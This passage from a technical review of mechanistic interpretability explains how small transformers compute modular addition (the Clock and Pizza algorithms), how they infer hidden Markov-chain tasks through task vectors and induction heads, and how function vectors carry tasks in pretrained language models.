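This midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line at half the angle of the sum. Zhong and colleagues call the resulting algorithm "Pizza" because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices.

For 11 + 3, the midpoint is (0.43, 0.25), at 30 degrees. For 5 + 9, which also equals 2 on the clock face, it is (−0.43, −0.25), in exactly the opposite direction. The network must treat the two alike, and it can do so with absolute values, which ReLU neurons provide as $|u| = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$. If $(x,y)$ is the midpoint, the two quantities

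$$|x| - |y| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt2}$$

approximately double its angle. Both examples give (0.18, 0.35), at about 63 degrees, and the nearest hour is 2. The feedforward nonlinearity has replaced the multiplication.

The Pizza's score for an answer is approximately

$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The first factor lowers confidence in the answer when the operands lie far apart on the circle. In 4 + 10, the operands are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and gives no direction. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$, so operands far apart on one are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent.

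### Telling the two apart

Gradient symmetricity, one of two measures that follow from the formulas, is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of an answer's score with respect to $E_a$ and $E_b$. The gradients agree in the Pizza, where the score depends only on the sum of the embeddings, but generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies the embeddings together.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on $a - b$. It is the standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In the Pizza algorithm, distance irrelevance is low because the difference largely determines the score.

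| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention | 33.36% | 0.85 |

The near-perfect symmetry in the first row is weak evidence for the Pizza in particular. Constant attention passes the two embeddings to the feedforward layer almost entirely as a sum, which makes the gradients similar whatever the network learned. The scores are stronger evidence. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of three circles in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula explained about 75 per cent, so even an incorrect formula can fit the scores fairly well.

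The researchers then trained networks whose attention mixed ordinary weights with constant ones in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the algorithm the networks learned changed from Pizza to Clock within a narrow range, and wider networks needed a larger share for this change. These results cover only networks that represented numbers on circles, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers the researchers trained.

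A transformer with ordinary attention does not always learn a Clock. It took several attempts, but one network with fully ordinary attention and eight times the standard width scored as a Pizza on both measures (0.995 and 0.156). Either the attention or the MLP can perform the nonlinear computation, depending on the size of the network and the course of training.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the two kinds of network differ so much. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, a number's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 determine its remainder modulo 12. For 11 + 3, both remainders are 2, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders, so the answer modulo 12 is 2.

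A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to work with. McCracken and colleagues argue that each frequency in the networks instead narrows the answer to a group of numbers near each other on that frequency's circle, and that several frequencies together single out one number. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their counts in trained networks fit that prediction. Different circuits could carry out this overall strategy, and McCracken and colleagues say this is true of the Clock and the Pizza.

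Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the circuits are equivalent too. They start from the finding that first-layer neurons, in networks with either kind of attention, receive roughly the sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$, as in the formula for $h$ above. If the two waves have the same phase $\varphi$, and $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the operands, the input to the neuron is

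$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\varphi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\varphi$$

If the phases are equal, all neurons of a given frequency depend on two quantities, twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. If the phases differ, the neurons depend on four quantities, the sine and cosine of each operand. Neither set of quantities includes the products that the Clock requires. The isolated circuit of Exoo and colleagues has equal phases by construction, because its head copies both numbers with the same matrix. Its feedforward layer therefore receives the same kind of input as in a Pizza.

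Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined one Clock network and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variance among the neurons of one frequency, and the points formed the same disc. They found similar patterns across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

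The evidence supports a strong resemblance but not the full conclusion, because a component that accounts for 1 per cent of the variance could still affect the answer. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also respond to $a+b$ directly, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. Some multiplication therefore takes place in those networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not test whether accuracy depends on this multiplication, which they could have done by fixing the attention weights at their averages. Nanda and colleagues had supported the original Clock account with ablations, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge.

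Some differences between the architectures remain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the distance between distributions, which is zero when they are identical. For the operand pairs that most activate each neuron, the distance between networks with constant and ordinary attention was 0.03, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 for the other pairs of architectures. But for gradient symmetricity, the distance between networks with constant and ordinary attention was 0.78. All these differences were statistically significant. The individual values overlap, so neither of the older measures can always identify a network's architecture. But Zhong and colleagues' account predicts some overlap, since they had already found a Pizza with ordinary attention.

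Papers from 2026 still describe the algorithm in different ways. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) presents the standard transformer for modular addition as a Clock, while *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of multiplication, cites both the two-algorithm result and the unification. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues treat the Pizza as a distinct computation and report that their networks did not use it. Most of those networks had no attention, so their results cannot show whether attention multiplies.

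Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. Sager and colleagues changed the training rule so that the computation spread over about 254 of a layer's 256 neurons instead of 154, and they still call it one algorithm because the periodic computation was the same. The routing claim depends on how computation is divided between attention and the feedforward layer. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the feedforward layer performs most of the nonlinear computation even in the network that was the standard example of attention performing it.

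### A plausible algorithm that the model does not follow

With modular addition, researchers worked backwards from a trained network to an algorithm. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, started with an algorithm and asked whether the network followed it. Their transformers received a number $N$ below 1,000, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, and had to output the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

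$$y = \Big\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \Big\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 200 in base 6 is 532, because $200 = 5\cdot 36 + 3\cdot 6 + 2$. Positions start at 0 on the right, so the digit at $D = 1$ is 3. The formula divides 200 by $B^D = 6$ to get 33.3, rounds down to 33, and takes the remainder after division by 6, which is 3. Unlike the operands in a sum, $D$ acts somewhat like a task token, since it determines which digit of the same number to return.

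Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks, which averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of $N$ and $B$ absent from the training data. They fitted linear probes to predict the intermediate quantities and scored each probe by $R^2$, the share of variance it explains. Probes at the token for $D$ recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 after the input stage and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96 by layer 2. Late in the network, a probe at an output position recovered the final answer with an $R^2$ of 0.94. This sequence roughly matches the order of steps in the formula.

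In one control, a linear regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained only half of the variance in the quotient, so the probes were not just exploiting a simple correlation with the inputs. But in another, probes recovered the intermediate quantities well from untrained networks with random weights, sometimes almost as well as after training. Random layers mix the inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can combine these mixtures into a good estimate, so its success need not reflect anything the network learned to compute.

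To see what the output positions use, the researchers first blocked their attention to the position of $D$ in selected layers:

| Layers blocked (numbered 0 to 9) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 9 | 32.06% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |

The early layers matter most, although the quotient is easiest to decode at layer 2 and remains decodable later. This is evidence against the idea that the output positions use the quotient only after it is fully computed, but it doesn't rule that out, because the quotient is already fairly easy to decode in the early layers.

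Patching gave a clearer answer. Darade and Thorat ran the network on one prompt and replaced the keys and values that the output positions received from the position of $D$ with those from a second prompt, the donor. They did this in every layer and left all other information as it was. If the position of $D$ supplies the quotient, a donor with a different $N$ or $B$ should change the answer. If it supplies only the digit position, the answer should change only when the donor has a different $D$. The examples below all patch into the prompt for 200, base 6 and position 1, whose answer is 3; the percentages are the averages from the experiment:

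| What differs in the donor | Example of a donor | Donor's answer | Runs that kept the original answer | Runs that gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 212, base 6, position 1 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 200, base 7, position 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 200, base 6, position 2 | 5 | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions thus take only the digit position from this route, and nothing that depends on the number or the base, even though a probe can read the quotient there almost perfectly. When the researchers patched only layer 1, the model gave the donor's answer in 68 per cent of runs. Much of the information about $D$ therefore passes through that layer.

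The model could still compute the quotient elsewhere and pass it to the output by another path, so Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that would preserve performance. When they kept about 20 per cent of the candidate connections, counted separately for each layer, accuracy averaged 93.4 per cent. In these reduced networks, information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ travelled to the output positions along mostly separate routes and combined only there. Of the 18 connections between positions that appeared in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three.

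These interventions rule out the staged route that the probes suggested, but the network might still compute the formula through similar steps at the output positions. Darade and Thorat did not analyse how the three inputs combine there. Their results support the idea that attention carries the instruction about which digit to return, but do not show whether the feedforward layers then compute that digit.

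## Inferring a hidden task from a sequence of states

In the experiments on named functions and on digits, one token specified the task. Without such a token, the network has to infer the task from the data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced how small transformers do this. Networks trained on few tasks learned to recognise which of those tasks had produced the input. Networks trained on more tasks could also learn to estimate the answer directly from the input, without identifying a stored task.

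### Two Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Here are two chains with the states `a` and `b`:

| Current state | Next state in the staying chain | Next state in the switching chain |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | `a` 80%, `b` 20% | `a` 20%, `b` 80% |
| `b` | `a` 20%, `b` 80% | `a` 80%, `b` 20% |

Knowing which chain produced `a a a b b b b a` helps to predict what follows. The chain can be inferred from pairs of neighbouring states. Five of the seven pairs here repeat a state, which makes the staying chain more likely. The frequencies of single states can't be used to tell the chains apart, because in the long run both chains spend half their time in each state.

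Before training, Gibson and colleagues drew the transition probabilities of K ten-state chains at random, with K between 8 and 1,024 in the main experiments. Each training sequence came from one of these chains and had up to 256 states. The network had two blocks with one attention head each, vectors of length 64, and 256 hidden units in each feedforward layer. It had to predict the next state at every position. The chain is the task here, and its table of probabilities is the function to apply to the current state.

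*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of training data and described four methods that the trained networks used. The methods differ in whether they rely on single states or pairs, and in whether they compare the sequence with stored chains or only count what occurs in it. Gibson and colleagues later found the same four methods and traced a circuit for each. The circuit that compares pairs with stored chains most closely matches the routing claim.

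### From pairs to a task vector

In this circuit, the first attention layer copies the previous state to each position, so that every position holds a pair. The first feedforward layer turns the pair into a new vector, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer spreads its weight across the sequence and averages these vectors. Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector, a term from earlier research on pretrained language models. Finally, the second feedforward layer combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one. If the states are numbered from $s_0$ to $s_n$, the whole computation is

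$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

where $\varphi_n$ is the task vector, $\hat{\pi}_n$ is the set of predicted probabilities and $\psi$ is the work of the last feedforward layer.

For the two chains above, a single number is enough for $\lambda$. Let it be 1 if the two states are the same and −1 if they differ. The sequence `a a a b b b b a` then gives

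$$\varphi_7 = \frac{1+1-1+1+1+1-1}{7} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

The positive value points to the staying chain. The current state is `a`, so the most likely next state is also `a`.

The same pairs determine the probability of each chain, and therefore of the next state. Each repeated state is four times as likely under the staying chain, and each change is four times as likely under the switching chain. With five repeats and two changes, the odds are $4^{5-2} = 64$ to 1 in favour of the staying chain, which gives it a probability of about 0.985 if both chains were equally common in training. The task posterior is the probability of each possible task given the sequence so far. Weighting the two chains' predictions by this posterior, the probability that the next state is `a` is $0.985 \cdot 0.8 + 0.015 \cdot 0.2 \approx 0.79$.

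Averaging over pairs suits this calculation because a sequence's log-probability under a chain is a sum over pairs, plus a term for the first state. In the example, the log odds are $n\varphi_n \log 4$, so the exact posterior depends on the length $n$ as well as on the average $\varphi_n$.

Both feedforward layers must be nonlinear. If $\lambda$ were linear, it would be the sum of one term for the previous state and one for the current state, so its average would depend only on how often each state occurs. In a long sequence, those frequencies are the same for both chains. The last layer must be nonlinear for the same reason as in the example of the identity and the swap, because one chain tends to keep the current state and the other tends to swap it.

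The first half of the routing claim therefore needs revising for this circuit. Attention collects evidence about the task rather than reading the task's name, and a feedforward layer has to prepare that evidence first.

### Removing connections

Gibson and colleagues ablated single connections between components rather than whole components. For each of 23 connections, they replaced the vector that one component passes to another with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the network's predictions changed. They then kept only the most important connections, ablated all the others together, and adjusted which ones they kept.

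In a network trained on 32 chains, the remaining circuit reproduced the full network's predictions reasonably well. Removing any of its connections made the match worse, and adding back one that had been cut helped little. In networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the same circuit performed poorly, and matching the full network required many more connections. The complete circuit is therefore well supported only when the number of chains, K, is small, although there is evidence for a task vector at larger K too.

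### Patching the task vector

Gibson and colleagues tested the task vector directly by patching the output of the second attention layer, at every position, from a sequence from one chain into a run on a sequence from another. Ramesh and colleagues did not report this kind of test for their named functions.

Suppose the donor sequence comes from the staying chain and ends in `a`, while the recipient comes from the switching chain and ends in `b`. If the patched vector carries the task, the network should apply the staying chain to `b` and predict `b`. If the vector carries the donor's answer, the network should predict `a`. It should also predict `a` if the patch has no effect, because the switching chain usually moves from `b` to `a`.

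The networks behaved as if the vector carried the task. Their predictions closely matched those of an ideal predictor that inferred the chain from the donor but took the current state from the recipient. (The main text is clear that predictions follow the donor's chain, though the appendix appears to swap the labels of the two patched conditions.) The effect also held with 64 and 128 chains, where the simple circuit was incomplete.

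Part of this result was almost guaranteed, because the first attention layer passes on little besides the previous state, so information about the rest of the sequence has to come through the second. It is more informative that the prediction still depended on the recipient's current state. This shows that the second attention layer supplies a task rather than an answer. Only the last feedforward layer comes after it, so that layer must combine the task with the state.

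### What the vector contains

Gibson and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the task vector and the chain, the number of bits the vector reveals about which chain produced the sequence. Identifying one of K equally likely chains takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains. The estimate rose towards this maximum during training. They calculated it from the pair vectors under a simplifying statistical assumption. They left out the network with 64 chains because its estimate fell late in training, probably as an artefact of the method.

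High mutual information does not show what form the information takes. A vector that simply recorded the frequencies of all pairs would also distinguish the chains. To separate the two possibilities, the researchers fitted one linear probe to predict the chain and another to predict the pair frequencies. A vector that is good for one purpose will be fairly good for the other, so they needed a standard of comparison. They built reference models whose vectors they had optimised for one purpose or the other, and scored each probe's loss $L$ as

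$$\tilde{L} = \frac{L_{\text{network}} - L_{\text{optimal}}}{L_{\text{cross}} - L_{\text{optimal}}}$$

A score of 0 means the network's vector is as good as one built for the purpose, and 1 means it is no better than one built for the other purpose. For pair frequencies, the score was above 1 at every width and number of chains tested. For the identity of the chain, it was below 1 when K was small enough for the network's width. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the vector represents the task posterior. This comparison is more informative than the accuracy of a single probe, but it does not show that the last layer uses the posterior in the form the probe found.

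Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, reached a similar conclusion with deeper, six-layer networks trained on three chains with six states each. They defined a chain's task vector as the average residual stream on long sequences from that chain, minus the overall average. As a sequence went on, the residual stream came close to a weighted mixture of the three task vectors, and the weights tracked the task posterior.

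They then replaced the weights with random ones and compared the network's predictions with those of the corresponding mixture of chains. The divergence between the two, which is zero for identical predictions, fell from 0.23 without the intervention to 0.06 with it. When they rotated the task vectors or assigned them to the wrong chains, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20. The intervention therefore worked because each vector represented a particular chain.

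Yan and colleagues also measured where the network combines the task with the current state. They calculated the share of variation in the residual stream that the sum of separate task and state vectors could not explain. This share rose from below 0.1 per cent in the first layer to 51 per cent in the last. In a comparison task, where each sequence consisted of rolls of one biased die and the current roll did not affect the next, it never exceeded 1.3 per cent. The network thus combined task and state mainly in its late layers, and did so in the task that required it. Because the measurement treats each layer as a whole, it does not separate the contributions of attention and the feedforward part.

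Not every hidden task produces a compact vector like this. In another experiment, the task was a particular string of 20 brackets scattered among random tokens. The number of open brackets explained only 16 to 42 per cent of the variation in the network's vectors, while the full sequence of brackets so far explained about 97 per cent, so the network kept the history instead of reducing it to a summary.

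### Copying from the context

A network can also predict the next state without storing any chains. The induction heads described earlier find previous occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. On a Markov chain, such a head can estimate the probabilities by averaging over all these occurrences, as *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) explains:

$$\hat{\pi}(s' \mid s_n) = \frac{\text{number of times } s' \text{ has followed } s_n}{\text{number of times any state has followed } s_n}$$

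In `a a a b b b b a`, the earlier occurrences of `a` are followed by `a`, `a` and `b`, so the induction head estimates a probability of 2/3 that the next state is `a`. This estimate uses only three of the seven pairs of adjacent states. The stored chains gave 0.79 because the network could use all seven pairs. But if the sequence came from a new chain, predictions from the stored chains could be badly wrong, while the induction head's estimates would approach the correct probabilities as the sequence grew.

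The difference is larger with ten states. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, for 128 chains, an ideal predictor that has stored the chains comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, while one that counts pairs needs about 10,000 to do comparably well.

Like the other circuit, the induction head starts with a first attention layer that copies the previous state to each position. The second attention layer then compares the current state with these copies and puts its weight on the positions where they match. In the trained networks, this comparison used the output of the first feedforward layer, and the last feedforward layer turned the resulting frequencies into scores. Attention therefore performs most of the computation that estimates the function, which contradicts the second half of the routing claim. Real heads may match less strictly, since *Induction Heads Interpolate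 N-Grams* (2026) argues that partial matches also contribute to the estimate.

### What more chains change

All the networks began by counting single states. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognise stored chains and never formed an induction head. Those trained on more chains did form one, and the change was sharp. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different random starting weights, the networks tended to form an induction head either early or not at all. Park and colleagues had found a comparable threshold at about 64 chains, measured at a fixed point in training. At the upper extreme, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, drew each sequence's chain from a distribution over chains instead of a fixed list, and their networks also formed induction heads.

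Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold as a race between two circuits. A circuit that recognises stored chains takes longer to learn when there are more of them, while an induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of K. Whichever circuit predicts well first removes much of the error that would have driven the other's development. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* had already described two largely independent circuits in another artificial task.

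Two experiments support this explanation. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous state by a factor of ten roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last feedforward layer a label for the correct chain raised the threshold about tenfold. Such a label serves the same purpose as a task token, so naming the task can change which mechanism a network learns. Results from networks with task tokens may therefore not apply to networks that must infer the task.

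An induction head may also be temporary. With somewhat more than 94 chains, networks formed one and later switched to using stored chains, which gave a lower training loss. The switch took longer as the number of chains, K, increased, and the trend suggests that it would never happen above about 7,000 chains. A second estimate, from the share of chains memorised, gives about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations of the point at which networks would memorise no chains, not of how many they can store. Beyond about 256 chains, the networks memorised only some of them.

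Gibson and colleagues attribute this upper limit mainly to the last feedforward layer. They built a reduced model that could average pair vectors but could not form an induction head. Removing one of the two hidden layers from its final feedforward part lowered the limit about tenfold, while adding a hidden layer to the part that encodes pairs made almost no difference. This supports the second half of the routing claim for stored chains, because the size of the part that applies the function limits how many functions the network can use. A larger task vector also raised the limit.

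Yan and colleagues give a different explanation for the change from stored tasks to general methods. In their experiments, three common tasks made up 90 per cent of the training data and a varying number of rare tasks shared the rest. When they kept the data per rare task constant, the change disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network wider only delayed it. They conclude that the change depends on data per task rather than capacity. The two accounts may be compatible, since the change Yan and colleagues studied could correspond to the threshold near 94, which Gibson and colleagues also explain by the speed of learning.

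The two mechanisms can coexist in one network. Yan and colleagues removed the directions of the common chains' task vectors from the residual stream. This erased all of the benefit that the network drew from context on those chains, but only 13 per cent of the benefit on new chains. Removing a different set of directions erased 2 per cent of the benefit on the common chains and nearly 100 per cent on the new ones.

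However, a task vector does not always imply stored tasks. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to use uniform weights, so no induction head could form. Networks whose vectors had about 100 dimensions or more still learned to predict new chains if they had trained on enough different ones. Ten states have 100 possible pairs, so a vector of that size can hold the frequency of every pair, and the last feedforward layer can calculate the prediction from these frequencies. The standard network has 64 dimensions, which leaves less room for them.

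### Attention maps without a task token

None of the attention maps in the stored-chain circuit shows which task the network has inferred. In the second layer, a position that attends evenly to 256 states gives each a weight of about 0.004. The first layer has a clear pattern, but it is the same for every chain: each position attends to the previous one. The evidence about the task is in the vectors that attention averages, which the maps don't show.

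The induction head has a much more striking map, with its weight concentrated on the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. But this circuit stores no tasks, so focused attention is a poor sign of task selection. Diffuse attention is no better, because first-layer attention was also spread almost evenly over the sequence early in training, when the networks only counted single states.

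During training on 128 chains, a network first counts single states, then forms an induction head, and finally recognises stored chains. An attention map or patching result therefore describes the network at only one point in its training. A network of the same design trained on 32 chains would skip the induction head.

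## Tasks given by examples in pretrained language models

The networks that Gibson and colleagues studied learned only Markov chains. Language models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text can infer a much wider range of tasks from a few examples. Given the prompt `fast → slow, big → small, clean →`, such a model will usually answer `dirty`, although nothing in the prompt names the task. Researchers call this in-context learning. The completed pairs are the demonstrations, and the last word, `clean`, is the query.

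The model gives its answer at the final arrow, so information about both the task and the query has to reach that position. In October 2023, two groups reported that a single vector can carry the task information.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether in-context learning separates into two stages. In the first, the model turns the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$. In the second, it applies $\theta$ to the query $x$:

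$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

Here $T$ is the whole model and $f$ is the second stage. A transformer doesn't have to work this way, because every layer can attend to both the demonstrations and the query. It could compare the query with each demonstration without ever forming a summary of the task.

To test the idea, they ran the model on a set of demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as `plum`, and stored the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. They then ran the model on only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the vector at the arrow with the stored one. The stored vector can't contain the answer to the real query, because the first run didn't include that query. The second run has no demonstrations, so the task can come only from the stored vector.

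Across seven models and 18 tasks with one-token answers, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the patch, the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent. The patch worked best at an intermediate layer.

In another test, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of a different task. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form in 95 per cent of cases. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task in 77 and 78 per cent of cases. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but the vector mostly determined the output.

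The patch also bears on the routing claim because it overwrites everything at the arrow, including whatever the earlier layers had copied from the real query. Some attention head after layer $L$ must therefore copy information from the query again, so attention is still needed after the task is set. Hendel and colleagues do not explain what then turns the query into the answer. Many attention and feedforward layers follow the patch here, whereas only one feedforward layer followed it in the two-layer network of Gibson and colleagues.

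### Causal mediation of attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They first averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, which gave a vector much like that of Hendel and colleagues. When they added this vector at layer 12 of GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), the model gave the right antonym for 24.3 per cent of queries given without demonstrations.

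They then used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a particular component. For the antonym task, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on antonym prompts that it answers correctly, and average the output of every head at the last token. The average for head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on task $t$ is $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, which gives prompts such as `fast → small, big → slow, clean →`. The words are the same, but they no longer show a consistent task.
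3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt and replace the output of one head with its average from the first step.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer, `dirty`, has risen.

The prompts in the first step have different queries, so averaging removes most of what is specific to one answer and keeps what antonym prompts have in common. If $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the correct answer and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ the probability the model gives it, the rise is the causal indirect effect:

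$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

If the probability of `dirty` is 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.11 after the replacement, the effect of that head is 0.06. To get the average indirect effect, one first averages over the $n$ shuffled prompts of each task, which gives $m_t$, and then over all $N$ tasks:

$$m_t = \frac{\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p_1) + \dots + \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p_n)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{m_1 + \dots + m_N}{N}$$

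This average favours heads that contribute to many tasks. A head with mean effects of 0.06, 0.04 and 0 on three tasks scores 0.033, slightly more than the 0.03 for a head with 0.09 on one task and 0 on the others.

GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the highest scores. Most were in the early-middle layers, and they attended mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as `slow` and `small`. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of these heads:

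$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set $\mathcal A$ is the same for every task, and only the averages differ.

### What a function vector can do

To test the vectors, Todd and colleagues added them to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through each model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French:

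| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | With function vector | Query alone | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly after ten intact demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. In GPT-J, the averaged residual stream did almost as well as the function vector on shuffled demonstrations (79.5 per cent) but far worse on the query alone (9.5 per cent).

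The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued the sentence "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a query word in place of x, it produced the query word's antonym 2.4 per cent of the time. With the antonym vector, it did so 52.7 per cent of the time, even though the correct completion is a synonym.

A vector could achieve some of this by favouring a suitable class of words. Applying the unembedding to the vector for capital cities gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" among the top tokens. To test this, Todd and colleagues constructed substitute vectors that matched only the original vectors' 100 highest-scoring tokens. For antonyms, the substitute reduced accuracy on the query alone from 48.2 to 4.8 per cent, so the original vector contains much more than a list of likely outputs. For capitals, accuracy fell less, from 83.2 to 58.1 per cent. Making city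 names in general more likely may be nearly enough there, because a country's name already makes its own capital more likely than others.

Some vectors could be combined by addition and subtraction. To get a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for naming the capital of the first item, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The combined vector produced the correct answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for ten demonstrations of the task and 15 per cent for a vector extracted from such demonstrations. The same arithmetic was correct only 7 per cent of the time for naming the antonym of the last item. For at least some tasks, choosing a word and transforming it seem to be separate parts of the instruction.

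### What the transfer leaves open

These results show that a small set of heads carries a signal that can make the model perform the task, but they don't identify which later components respond to that signal.

Antonyms are a case of the swap described earlier, since `hot` becomes `cold` and `cold` becomes `hot`. If a model would otherwise repeat the query, adding a fixed vector just before the unembedding cannot reverse both answers, so some nonlinear step must come after the vector is added. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers. They concluded that the vectors trigger nonlinear computation in the layers that follow.

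This computation could take place in the feedforward layers, but it could also involve attention, because adding a vector to the stream changes the queries that later heads compute and therefore how strongly they attend to each word. The selection procedure can't distinguish these possibilities. It tested only attention heads, so it would have missed a feedforward layer that helped to represent the task.

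### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before 2023, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. But literal copying cannot complete `clean →` with `dirty`, because `dirty` is not in the prompt.

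Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score, based on its causal indirect effect. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads on each score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads were at around the same percentiles for function-vector score.

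Removing many induction heads also removes heads that carry the task, so a simple ablation is misleading. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and removed function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

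The comparison is somewhat tilted towards function-vector heads, since the researchers selected them for their effect on this kind of prompt. To reduce this bias, they scored heads on 26 tasks and measured the damage from removing them on 19 others. Much of the earlier evidence for induction heads used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in all but the smaller models.

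Induction heads also appear earlier in training than function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, they formed around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. Gibson and colleagues' networks trained on 128 chains similarly formed an induction head before they recognised stored chains. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the later mechanism, but they have not tested this by suppressing induction heads during training.

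### The same task in another format

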